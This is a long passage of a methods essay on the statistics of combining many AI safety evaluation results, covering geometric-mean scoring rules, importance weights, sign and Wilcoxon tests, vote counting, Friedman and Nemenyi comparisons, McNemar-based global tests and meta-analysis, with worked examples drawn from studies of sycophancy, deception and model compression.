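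A developer may also inflate some of the scores by training on the evaluations. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a leaderboard's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to take first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, half of the models would need at least 13 tasks if the ranking used the mean and at least 12 if it used the median, so the median offered no extra protection. But beating one baseline is much easier than beating thousands of competitors, and one inflated score may be enough to make the mean effect positive.

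### The geometric-mean rule

Chen and colleagues needed a single score for each method, because their AI agents would search for whatever raised it. For each failure they studied, such as sycophancy, they calculated the closed fractions *c* on three to five evaluations and took their geometric mean:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

If the trained model fails to beat the baseline on any one evaluation, the score is zero, however much it gains on the rest. (A separate check rejects methods that damage general capabilities.) Some invented results for three evaluations show what the rule rewards:

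| Closed fractions | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 36% |
| 98%, 51%, 1% | 50% | 17% |
| 100%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 0% |

Among methods with the same mean, the rule gives the highest score to the one with the most even gains. Doubling any one of three fractions raises the score by 26%, so moving an evaluation from 1% to 2% raises it as much as moving another from 40% to 80%. An agent therefore has a strong incentive to work on whichever evaluation has improved least.

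The geometric mean favors even gains, which had a large effect on the sycophancy scores. Among agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning on public data, the best method closed 41% of the gap on an evaluation of feedback but only 1.5% on one about personal conflicts, for a score of 6.0%. That score implies about 3.5% on the third evaluation and a plain mean of about 15%. With no restriction on the training method, the best result was 67.7% on feedback and 33.3% on personal conflicts, for a score of 26.4% and an implied plain mean of about 36%. The second method was therefore a little over twice as good as the first by the plain mean, but more than four times as good by the geometric mean.

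The rule, under which a single regression reduces the whole score to zero, also affected what people proposed. One human researcher in the study avoided preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, partly because it sometimes makes behaviour worse.

This strictness guards against methods that improve results on only one test. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, but scored them on only one evaluation. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that evaluation, −11.9% on a second and 2.0% on a third. The mean of the three is 20%, while the geometric-mean rule gives zero. Zero may be too harsh, because the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on a held-out test in which the model uses tools. The benefit clearly extended beyond the evaluation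 the method trained for, though unevenly.

A score just above zero is weak evidence of improvement. Chen and colleagues tested how well scores predicted behaviour elsewhere by putting four deception methods through an audit, in which an AI auditor improvises conversations with the model and grades its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher grades being worse. The untrained model received 7.5. A method near the bottom of those with positive scores received 8.1, which was significantly worse. A method from the middle of the ranking received 5.4 and the overall winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The scores separated poor methods from decent ones, but they did not show that the winner was better than an average method.

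On the ten-evaluation table the rule gives zero, because evaluations 9 and 10 are below the baseline. It would also give zero to both the main OpenAI result and the health-only result, because neither model beat the baseline on every evaluation. The rule treats a tiny loss the same as a catastrophic one. It also doesn't account for chance, so the small loss on evaluation 9 would give zero by itself, even though it could well be random.

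This problem gets worse as the number of evaluations grows. In the earlier example, where the true effect is +2 everywhere and each standard error is 1.5, the chance that at least one observed effect is zero or negative is 32% with four evaluations, 62% with ten and 99% with fifty. The geometric-mean rule is reasonable for choosing among methods that target one failure and produce large changes on a handful of related evaluations, but it is nearly useless for estimating what a method does across fifty different behaviours.

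Chen and colleagues changed the rule when they had agents work on ten kinds of failure at once. The untrained models already did well on most of them, so a method could easily leave one unchanged and score zero under the old rule. The revised score is the share of the ten that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the closed fractions for those that improved. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method improved all ten, with closed fractions from 9.4% to 53.7%. Its score was 21.6%, close to the median of 19.8% and the mean of 25.5%. The choice of summary matters much less when every effect is positive and none is close to zero.

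The revised rule removes the sudden drop to zero, but its score does not depend on the size of any loss. If the baseline were 60 out of 100 on every evaluation in the ten-evaluation table, where eight of the ten improved, the revised score would be about 4.8%. It would be the same if evaluation 10 had fallen by 40 points instead of 9. Chen and colleagues therefore added a separate rule that rejects any method with a statistically significant loss on any of the ten evaluations.

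A geometric mean can be less harsh than this. *fev-bench* (2025), a set of forecasting tests, uses one to average the ratios of each model's error to a baseline's error. If a model halves the baseline's error on one test and doubles it on another, the ratios are ½ and 2, and their geometric mean is 1, or no overall change. An arithmetic mean would give 1.25 and make the model look worse than the baseline. The choice of baseline also doesn't affect how the models rank, because changing it multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same number.

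Safety researchers could do the same with failure rates. If the scores in the two OpenAI results above are pass rates, the failure rates fell to 0.69 and 0.28 of their original values. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.44, a typical reduction of 56%. An evaluation with no change has a ratio of 1, which does not cancel gains elsewhere, and one where failures increased has a ratio above 1. Only a failure rate of exactly zero is a problem, because it makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other results are. *fev-bench* prevents this by limiting every ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

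Another way to penalise low scores is to use the *harmonic mean*, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how models handle long texts, uses it to combine three category scores. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, whereas the arithmetic mean is 70. (The paper gives 50.6 for this example, but its formula gives 54.) Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean hardly changed the ranking of 26 models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995. That is reassuring for leaderboards of overall ability, where a model that is strong in one category tends to be strong in the others. The choice may matter more for a safety method, because its effects are often much less even and some are negative.

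### Weighting by importance

An unweighted mean gives every evaluation equal weight, so whoever selects the evaluations also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much each behaviour counts. Splitting an evaluation into three parts and listing them separately would triple its influence on the average. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two of the three sycophancy evaluations are parts of the same published test, so that test accounts for two thirds of their combined weight.

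To make the choice explicit, one gives each effect *d* a weight *w* and calculates

weighted mean = (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

Suppose evaluation 10 measures whether a model helps people make weapons, and the other nine measure less serious failures. If those nine each have a weight of 1, the weighted mean reaches zero when evaluation 10 has a weight of about 4.4. The average effect is therefore harmful for anyone who thinks the weapons evaluation is at least five times as important as each of the others. Without evaluation 8, a weight of 1.5 would be enough.

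Such a break-even weight is often more useful than a weighted mean, because readers who disagree about the right weights can still draw their own conclusions from it. An analyst can also report the range of results that reasonable weights allow. If every weight in the table lies between 0.5 and 2, the weighted mean can be anything from about 0 to 8.3 points, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on what one values, even before counting statistical uncertainty.

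In principle, weights could come from an estimate of harm. If training removes a fraction *c* of each kind of failure in actual use, the harm it prevents is the sum of *H* × *c*, where *H* is the harm the baseline causes through that failure (the number of failures times the harm from each). Suppose flattery does one unit of harm in one conversation out of a hundred, and dangerous help does 100,000 units in one out of a million. The expected harm per conversation is then 0.01 units from flattery and 0.1 from dangerous help, so dangerous help should get ten times the weight. But if its estimated frequency is ten times too high, the two should have equal weight, and errors of that size are hard to rule out for rare and severe failures.

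Statisticians often weight by precision, which gives noisy evaluations less influence and makes the average more accurate. In the table, this would give evaluation 9 the most weight because its standard error is the smallest, regardless of how important the evaluation is. *Balance of Benchmarks* assigns weights based on written descriptions of the evaluations. Descriptions can help identify overlapping evaluations, but they aren't enough to determine how much worse one failure is than another.

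How much weight each evaluation should get is a question of values, and a method's developers have an interest in the answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues make a related point about the traits they trained, writing that public deliberation and democratic input should inform which values advanced AI systems ultimately embody. For a single study, a more modest safeguard is to have someone outside the team set the weights before anyone sees the results. Some priorities can't be expressed as weights in an average. If no reduction in flattery could justify more help with weapons, no finite weight on the weapons evaluation is large enough, and that evaluation needs a separate requirement that the model must meet whatever its average.

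## When being better on most evaluations counts as evidence

Counting wins avoids most of the choices about scale, because a gain counts as a win whatever unit it is measured in. The analyst still has to check whether chance could explain a count such as the eight wins in the ten-evaluation table.

### The sign test

The *sign test* treats each evaluation as a coin toss. If the intervention has no effect on an evaluation, the two models' scores differ only by chance, and each model is equally likely to score higher. The evaluations can differ in length, noise and units because the test uses only which model scored higher on each one.

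Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Exactly eight heads appear in 45 of them, nine heads in 10, and ten heads in one. The chance of at least eight heads is therefore 56/1,024, or 5.5%. Eight losses would have been just as surprising, so a two-sided test doubles this to get a p-value of 0.109. For *w* wins in *n* evaluations, where *w* is more than half of *n*, the general formula is

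p = 2 × [C(*n*, *w*) + C(*n*, *w* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *w*) is the number of ways to choose *w* evaluations from *n*.

Eight wins in ten is not significant at the 0.05 level, and the share of wins needed falls as the number of evaluations grows:

| Evaluations | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Share of wins | p-value at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not possible | – | 0.063 for five wins |
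| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.041 |
| 53 | 35 | 66% | 0.03 |

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives a rule of thumb for larger sets of evaluations. The number of wins needed is half the number of evaluations plus the square root of that number. For 53 evaluations this gives 34 wins, one fewer than the exact calculation requires.

The OpenAI results are far beyond these thresholds. The model trained on the full set of traits won on 44 of 53 evaluations, which gives a p-value of about 1.2 in a million. The health-only model won on 17 of 19, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007. Both p-values assume that the evaluations are independent, and they are too small if the results are positively correlated. They also apply only to these particular models, not to the method in general.

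Reporting the share of wins with a confidence interval helps, as McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, suggest for medical reviews. Eight wins in ten evaluations is 80%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. For 44 wins in 53, the interval is 71% to 91%. If the evaluations are like independent draws from a wider population of evaluations, the interval gives the plausible range for the share of that population on which the trained model would score higher.

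The sign test is weak because it ignores the size of the effects. Suppose again that the true effect is +2 points on every evaluation and each standard error is 1.5. The trained model would win any given evaluation 91% of the time, but a sign test on ten evaluations would be significant only 77% of the time. A test of the mean effect that used the known standard errors would be significant 99% of the time. Demšar generally prefers a test based on ranks, which takes some account of size. A non-significant count also doesn't show that the intervention did nothing. If it greatly improved half of the behaviours and greatly worsened the other half, the trained model would be expected to win about half of the evaluations, just as it would if the intervention had no effect.

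### Counting only significant results

Some researchers count a win only if the difference on that evaluation is statistically significant, usually on the grounds that some wins are luck. Demšar surveyed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning for 1999 to 2003 and found that in three of the five years, this was more common than counting every win.

In the conventional way of counting results, known as *vote counting*, the analyst sorts them into significant gains, significant losses and everything else, and the largest group decides the verdict. The ten-evaluation table has three significant gains (evaluations 3, 7 and 8), one significant loss (evaluation 10) and six results that are neither, so the analyst would conclude that the intervention has no effect. Two of the three gains are barely significant. If the standard error on evaluation 3 had been 1.55 instead of 1.5,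 its gain of 3 points would not have been significant.

Demšar answers the argument about luck with a thought experiment. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a statistically significant margin. Any one win could be due to chance, but it is implausible that all of them are. A sign test would overwhelmingly reject the null hypothesis, whereas counting only significant wins would give a total of zero.

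Adding more evaluations can make the problem worse. In 1980 the statisticians Hedges and Olkin examined the rule of concluding that a treatment works if a large enough proportion of studies find a significant positive result. They showed that this rule can become less likely to detect a real effect as studies accumulate.

The earlier example, with a true effect of +2 points and a standard error of 1.5, shows why. A gain is significant only if the observed effect is at least 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94 points. This happens only 27% of the time, so each evaluation's *power*, its chance of detecting the effect, is 27%. Luck may push the share of significant gains above half when there are few evaluations, but as their number grows, the share settles close to 27% and a majority becomes almost impossible.

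| Evaluations | Chance that more than half show a significant gain | Chance that the sign test is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 53 | 0.01% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, the method improves every behaviour and each added evaluation strengthens the evidence for it, yet the vote becomes increasingly certain to miss the improvement. Requiring only a third of the results to be significant gains delays the fall in the chance of detecting it but does not prevent it. That chance is then 26% with ten evaluations and 14% with 53.

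The rule works when individual evaluations have enough statistical power. With a true effect of +4 instead of +2, each would have a 76% chance of showing a significant gain, and adding evaluations would make a majority more likely. The OpenAI study may be such a case, since 30 of its 53 evaluations showed significant gains. But the verdict would still depend on how many items each evaluation contained. With half as many items, the same models would have had standard errors about 40% larger, and losing only four of the significant gains would have removed the majority.

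In their chapter of the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to combining medical studies, McKenzie and Brennan call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". They accept counts based on the direction of effects, but only when studies report too little to combine the effects. They also warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are an informal kind of vote counting, often with no stated rule for what counts as a benefit.

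Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, similarly advise using a vote count alone only when no study provides enough information to estimate an effect. This rarely applies to a safety team, which has both models' scores on every evaluation, and usually on each item too, so it can calculate all the effects and their standard errors.

Selecting only the significant results also exaggerates the size of the benefit. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a psychology review of whether people who understand their situation better also perform better. The review averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations and got 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 reported correlations and got 0.29. In the ten-evaluation table, the three significant gains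 average 11 points, but the average of all ten effects is 3 points.

### Where counting directions goes wrong

Counting how many scores rise and fall is a valid test, but it can mislead. Suppose a method raises nine scores by 0.1 points each and lowers the tenth by 40. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.021 in the method's favour, although the mean effect is −3.9 points. The p-value would be the same if the nine gains were 20 points each and the loss were 0.1.

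Demšar considers this resistance to extreme results an advantage, because people usually prefer an algorithm that behaves well on as many problems as possible. That preference is reasonable for software that sorts medical records or recognises mushrooms, but it is a poor rule for choosing a safety method if the one large loss is on an evaluation of whether the model helps with weapons.

The coin-toss argument assumes that the two models never tie. Demšar recommends splitting ties evenly between the two sides, because they support the null hypothesis, but many textbooks drop them. The choice can decide whether a result is significant. In one of Demšar's examples, a tuned version of a decision-tree program beat the untuned version on ten datasets, lost on two and tied on two. Splitting the ties gives 11 wins out of 14, which Demšar reports as significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact two-sided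 p-value is 0.057. The critical values in Demšar's table are labelled two-tailed but match a one-tailed test. Dropping the ties gives 10 wins out of 12 and a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

On one of the tied datasets, both versions had a perfect score. Two models tie in the same way on a safety evaluation when both refuse every harmful request. Such an evaluation is so easy that it can't show which model is safer, so it seems better to drop it from the test and report it separately. In the OpenAI study, some of the nine evaluations on which the trained model did not do better may have been ties. The p-value above is based on counting all nine as losses, which is the cautious choice.

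Near-ties are more common. A win by a tenth of a point counts as a full win, though the difference may be too small to matter. An analyst can set a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of effects judged negligible, and treat everything inside it as a tie. With a range from −1 to +1 in the ten-evaluation table, evaluations 2 and 5 become ties, leaving six wins and two losses, and the p-value rises from 0.109 to 0.29. The Bayesian sign test treats practical ties as a separate outcome. The analyst has to set the range before seeing the effects, since otherwise they could choose one that removes inconvenient losses.

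Adding evaluations after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a method wins on eight of ten evaluations, and the team then runs two more. Winning both would make it ten out of twelve and lower the p-value to 0.039, but a method that did nothing would have a one-in-four chance of winning both. Now suppose a team always starts with ten evaluations and adds one at a time, up to twenty, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the method does nothing, the team will find a significant difference 8.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% if it always stops at ten.

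Leaving evaluations out is much worse. If a team runs fifteen evaluations of a useless method and reports only the ten most favourable, it will show at least nine wins about 30% of the time. Jagadeesh and colleagues report nine wins out of ten on "retained" health and mental-health evaluations, those for which both models had results at the same training step. This filter would bias the count only if the reason for a missing result were related to which model was ahead.

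Small choices within each evaluation can also add up. A team may try two wordings of a prompt, or two thresholds for the grader, and keep the one that makes its model look better. Suppose this raises an ineffective method's chance of winning each evaluation from 50% to 65%. The sign test will then wrongly favour the method 9% of the time with ten evaluations, 25% with twenty and about 50% with 53. Adding evaluations makes the bias more damaging because the test becomes more sensitive to it.

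Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found the same pattern in simulations that combined effect sizes. When slight selective reporting raised each study's false-positive rate from 2.5% to 8%, combining ten studies produced a false positive 83% of the time.

**One evaluation split into several.** Many evaluations report subscores, such as scores for different kinds of deception. If evaluation 1 in the table had three subscores, all favouring the trained model, listing them separately would turn eight wins out of ten into ten out of twelve. The p-value would again fall to 0.039, this time without any new data. Splitting evaluation 10 into three losses would instead raise it to 0.39.

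McKenzie and Brennan allow each study to contribute only one outcome. In their invented example, fifteen trials measured mothers' satisfaction with maternity care in 32 ways, with up to eleven measures in a single trial. The reviewers wrote down in advance which measure they would use, starting with overall satisfaction if it was available. A safety team could do the same by naming one main score for each evaluation before testing. *Six ways to handle dependent effect sizes in meta-analytic structural equation modeling* reports simulations in which the alternative, treating related results as separate studies, led to high false-positive rates.

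Grouping subscores creates a different problem if one favourable subscore counts as a win. In the psychology review that Bakdash and colleagues criticised, a paper got full marks if at least one of its results was significant, however many others were not. Suppose each of ten safety evaluations has three independent subscores and the method has no effect. The trained model will do better on at least one of the three 87.5% of the time. A team that called each such evaluation a win would get at least nine wins 64% of the time.

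### What a win count can support

For a win count to be good evidence, the team has to choose the evaluations before seeing the results, report all of them and count each one once. It also has to decide in advance how to treat ties and which direction is safer, which is not always obvious. If an evaluation scores every refusal as safe, including refusals of harmless requests, a model can win by becoming less useful. The p-value is valid only if the evaluations are close to independent or the calculation allows for their correlation. If the claim is about the training method and not just one trained model, chance differences between training runs must also be unlikely to explain the count.

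When these conditions hold, a high count supports the claim that the intervention improves scores on most evaluations of the kind tested. This can be valuable because a method that gives small gains on 44 evaluations has probably changed something more general than a method that gives a huge gain on only one.

But the count does not show how large the improvement is. The trained model won on 14 of the 16 OpenAI evaluations that use real user traffic (88%) and on 30 of the other 37 (81%). Its win rate was slightly higher on real traffic, but its mean gain there was less than a third of its mean gain on the other evaluations. A developer deciding whether the method is worth using needs the mean gains much more than the win rates.

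The best argument for counting wins is that it needs no common scale. Demšar points out that averaging scores makes little sense if they are not comparable, but that the sign test, which counts wins, does not require them to be. The direction of an effect is the same on every reasonable scale, so two analysts who disagree about how to compare a jailbreak with a flattering answer can still agree on the number of wins.

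People judging the method will need some way to compare the evaluations once the method has a drawback or does worse on one of them, as it does on evaluation 10.

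## Frequentist tests that combine the evaluations

Tests that use the size of each effect as well as its direction draw on more of the data than a count of wins. But on the ten-evaluation table, common tests of this kind give p-values ranging from 0.33 to less than one in a billion. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests have different null hypotheses.

One possible null hypothesis is that the intervention has no effect on any evaluation. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, call this the *global null* and point out that rejecting it lets us conclude only that the intervention affects at least one evaluation. Another null hypothesis is that the effects average zero across evaluations of the kind tested. If gains and losses cancel out, the second hypothesis is true even though the global null is false.

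### The t-test and the Wilcoxon test

The *paired t-test* is the usual test of whether an average effect is zero. It treats the ten effects as a sample from a wider population of effects and uses their spread to judge how far the sample mean might be from the population mean. The statistic is

*t* = mean effect / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the effects and *n* is the number of evaluations. In the ten-evaluation table the mean is 3.03 and *s* is 8.85, so the standard error of the mean is 8.85/√10 = 2.80 and *t* is 1.08. With ten evaluations, that gives a p-value of 0.31.

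The standard errors of the separate evaluations don't need to appear in the formula, because sampling noise already increases *s* by making the observed effects more spread out.

Demšar has three objections to the t-test. It relies on an average, which means little if the evaluations have no common scale. With fewer than about 30 evaluations, it also requires the effects to follow a normal distribution, and that is too few to check whether they do. Finally, an extreme result inflates *s*. Without evaluation 10, for example, the other nine effects would give a p-value of 0.15. If the gain on evaluation 8 were then 5 points instead of 26, the p-value would be 0.01, so a worse result for the intervention would look like stronger evidence in its favour.

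Demšar recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which replaces the effects with ranks. The analyst first ignores the signs and ranks the effects from smallest to largest:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Effect | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.2 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +3.0 | +4.0 | −9.0 | +26.0 |

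The test then sums the ranks of the gains and the losses separately. The losses have ranks 3 and 9, which sum to 12, and the gains' ranks sum to 43. If the intervention made no difference, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss. There are 1,024 ways to label the ranks as gains or losses, and in 67 of them the losses sum to 12 or less. Doubling 67/1,024 for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.13. The smaller sum would have to be 8 or less for significance at the 0.05 level.

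The Wilcoxon test can be much more sensitive than the sign test, which counts only wins. In Demšar's comparison of a tuned and an untuned decision-tree program on 14 datasets, the sign test gave a p-value of 0.057. The two losses were fairly small, so the rank sums were 93 and 12, which give a Wilcoxon p-value of about 0.01.

Demšar also compared the tests on 1,000 random selections of ten datasets from a collection of forty. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test for almost every pair of algorithms. The extra rejections were probably mostly correct, because the Wilcoxon test's false-positive rate is reliable whenever the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, even if they are far from normal. But nobody knew which differences were real, so the comparison can't confirm this. If the differences are normally distributed, the t-test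 is more powerful.

The Wilcoxon test's symmetry assumption may fail in a safety study. If an intervention slightly worsens most behaviours and greatly improves a few, its effects are skewed, and a small p-value may reflect the skew even though the average effect is zero. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) note in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the sign test does not assume symmetry.

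To rank the effects, the analyst also needs a scale on which they can at least be ordered. For example, the order of the OpenAI gains on coding problems and alignment questions depends on whether they are measured in points or as fractions of the gap closed.

The Wilcoxon test's greatest weakness for safety is that extreme results have little effect on it, which is an advantage in other settings. If the loss on evaluation 10 were 90 points instead of 9, the p-value would rise only from 0.13 to 0.16.

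The OpenAI results would probably be significant even under the t-test. With a mean gain of 9.1 points over 53 evaluations, the p-value would be below 0.05 unless the standard deviation of the effects exceeded 33 points, which is implausibly large. For the health-only model, with a mean gain of 11.3 points over 19 evaluations, the standard deviation would have to exceed 23 points. However, if luck in a training run raises every score by the same amount, neither test can detect it, because the mean rises but the spread stays the same. Both tests also assume that the evaluations are independent.

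### Several interventions at once

A team may want to compare several safety methods on the same evaluations. The *Friedman test* checks whether there are any differences among them. On each evaluation, the analyst ranks the methods from best (1) to worst (*k*), then averages each method's ranks over the *N* evaluations. If the methods are equally good, every average rank *R* should be close to (*k* + 1)/2. The statistic measures how far the averages depart from that value:

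χ² = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [sum of *R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4].

Because this version rejects too rarely, Demšar recommends a correction by Iman and Davenport:

*F* = (*N* − 1)χ² / (*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²).

Demšar compares four versions of the decision-tree program on 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96, which give χ² = 9.28 and *F* = 3.69. This *F* is above the 0.05 significance cut-off of 2.85, so at least one version differs from the others.

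A follow-up test is needed to find out which. The *mean-ranks test*, also known as the Nemenyi test, treats two methods as different if their average ranks differ by at least

*q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*)),

where *q* includes a correction for the number of pairs. In the example, this minimum is 1.25, but the largest difference between any two versions is 1.18. The conclusion is therefore that some versions differ, but not which ones. If the only question is whether each tuned version beats the untuned one, there are three comparisons instead of six and the minimum falls to about 1.17. One tuned version then passes.

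The mean-ranks test often misses differences. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) compared five algorithms on 30 datasets. The test detected differences for four of the ten pairs, whereas the most powerful alternative correction detected them for eight.

A more fundamental objection from Benavoli and colleagues is that the verdict on two methods can depend on the other methods in the comparison. In one of their examples, algorithms A and B are tested on 20 datasets. Each beats the other by 30 points on ten of them, so a direct comparison gives a p-value of 1. They then add three more algorithms, which mostly fall between A and B when B is ahead but not when A is ahead. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which is significant under the mean-ranks test because it exceeds the required 1.4.

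This could easily happen in a safety paper that includes weaker variants of its own method, for example with one component removed. Suppose a new method and an older one each win on ten of 20 evaluations, and the table includes three variants of the new method. When the older method wins, the new one may come second, one rank behind. When the new method wins, its variants may take the next three places and push the older method down to fifth. Although the two methods won equally often, the average difference is again a significant 1.5 ranks in favour of the new method.

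Adding other methods can also hide a real difference. In a second example from Benavoli and colleagues, B is better than A, and a sign test on 20 datasets detects this 94% of the time. When three much better algorithms are added, the mean-ranks test detects it only 4.6% of the time. In a comparison on 54 real datasets, whether two versions of a standard classifier differed significantly depended on which two other algorithms were included. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. A Wilcoxon test on the pair alone gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of that choice.

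Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend testing each pair directly with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, then correcting for the number of pairs. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) object in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that the correction still lets other methods affect whether a pair's difference is significant. They made the difference between two algorithms significant by replacing a third algorithm in the comparison with another. They propose a matrix that shows the results for each pair separately and emphasizes the size of the differences more than their significance.

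Mean ranks' dependence on which other methods are included is worse than a correction's dependence on the number of tests. A correction is meant to become stricter as tests are added, because the risk of a false positive grows. With mean ranks, adding a third method can change the estimated difference between two others, and there is no similar reason for it to do so. This problem does not arise when a single intervention is compared with its baseline, in which case the Friedman test reduces to the sign test.

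### Testing for an effect on any evaluation

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops three tests of the global null to check whether making a language model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. A common way to cut the cost is to store the model's numbers with less precision, which may do no harm or may cause a small loss of accuracy across many tasks.

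All three tests build on a method that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose both models answer the same pass-or-fail items. Items that both pass or both fail provide no evidence about which model is better. Let *b* be the number that only the original model passes and *c* the number that only the cheaper model passes. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value for a decline is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses. This is the sign test applied to items instead of evaluations.

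There are three ways to extend this to several evaluations:

- The *pooled test* adds up *b* and *c* over all the evaluations and treats them as one large test. Evaluations with more disagreements have more influence.
- The *largest-drop test* divides each decline by its standard error and takes the largest result. A simulation then shows how often chance alone would produce a decline that large somewhere in the set.
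- *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value for each of the *T* evaluations and combines them into −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_T). If the evaluations are independent and there is no decline on any of them, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom.

Which test has the most power depends on how widespread the decline is. The table shows the chance of detecting two kinds of decline at the 0.05 level, assuming ten equally precise evaluations:

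| True change | Pooled | Fisher | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evaluation gets worse by one standard error | 94% | 90% | 45% |
| One gets worse by four standard errors, the other nine don't change | 35% | 78% | 93% |

Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 evaluations. The pooled test is the most powerful when there is a small decline on every evaluation, but nine evaluations with no change can dilute a serious decline on the tenth. The largest-drop test is better at detecting a serious decline on one evaluation and worse at detecting a small decline on all of them. Fisher's method does reasonably well in both cases. They suggest raising an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. The false-positive rate could then be as high as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations.

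Their main case is Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it with some of its intermediate results in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers and tested it on six evaluations with 25,282 items in total. Accuracy was 0.79 points lower. It fell on three evaluations, did not change on two and rose on one, so a count of wins would provide little evidence. A paired t-test on the six differences gives a p-value of 0.30.

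The pooled test gives a p-value of 0.000017. The original model passed 1,241 items that the cheaper version failed, and the cheaper version passed 1,042 that the original failed. A fair coin tossed 2,283 times would almost never split this unevenly. The result depends on comparing the models item by item, which gives a standard error of 0.19 points. The standard error would be about 0.44 points if the two accuracies came from separate sets of items. Fisher's method and the largest-drop test also detect the decline, with p-values of 0.0004 and 0.0009.

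The pooled test shows that this version of the model is less accurate on items like those in the six evaluations. The t-test result is consistent with this, because the t-test measures whether accuracy would fall on average across other evaluations, and six evaluations with such different results are too few to show that.

The three tests gave conflicting results for another compressed version of the same model. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on a science evaluation with 1,192 items, 17 items changed from pass to fail and only 4 from fail to pass. The largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. In the pooled total, a small improvement on the largest evaluation, with 12,032 items, partly offset this decline.

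Some items switch between pass and fail even when the model is unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues ran the original model a second time, rounding errors switched the result on 1.3% of the items. The changes went almost equally in both directions, and the pooled p-value was 0.63. A rule that reported a decline whenever many answers changed could give a false alarm because of this noise.

A safety team can use the same tests to look for gains or losses. In the ten-evaluation table, evaluation 10 is three standard errors below zero. If training had no effect, the chance of a loss that extreme on at least one of ten independent evaluations would be 1.3%, so the loss is significant under the largest-drop test. Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.44 for a loss, because eight gains dilute the losses. Its p-value for a gain is less than one in a billion, mostly because of evaluation 8. The tests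 can find both a gain and a loss because each result concerns only *some* evaluation in the set.

Dror and colleagues describe a way to test the stronger claim that the intervention improved at least *u* of the evaluations. One version sets aside the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and applies Fisher's method to the rest. For the ten-evaluation table, the p-value is 0.007 for at least two improvements, 0.028 for at least three and 0.10 for at least four. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least three of the ten evaluations truly improved. With a more cautious version, which does not require the evaluations to be independent, the analyst can claim only that at least one improved.

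The global null suits compression better than safety training. A compressed model comes from the same training run as the original, so it is reasonable to ask whether compression changed anything at all. Models from separate training runs almost always differ a little, so with enough items the pooled test would be significant even for a baseline and a retrained copy.

### Fixed-effect and random-effects meta-analysis

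*Meta-analysis* combines estimates from separate studies, most often medical trials, into a single estimate. A safety team can use the same calculation with evaluations in place of trials. It uses the standard error of each effect, which the t-test does not, and it doesn't need the data on individual items that the pooled test requires.

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the *Cochrane Handbook*, describe two main versions. The *fixed-effect* version gives each effect *d* a weight *w* = 1/SE², so that precise results count for more:

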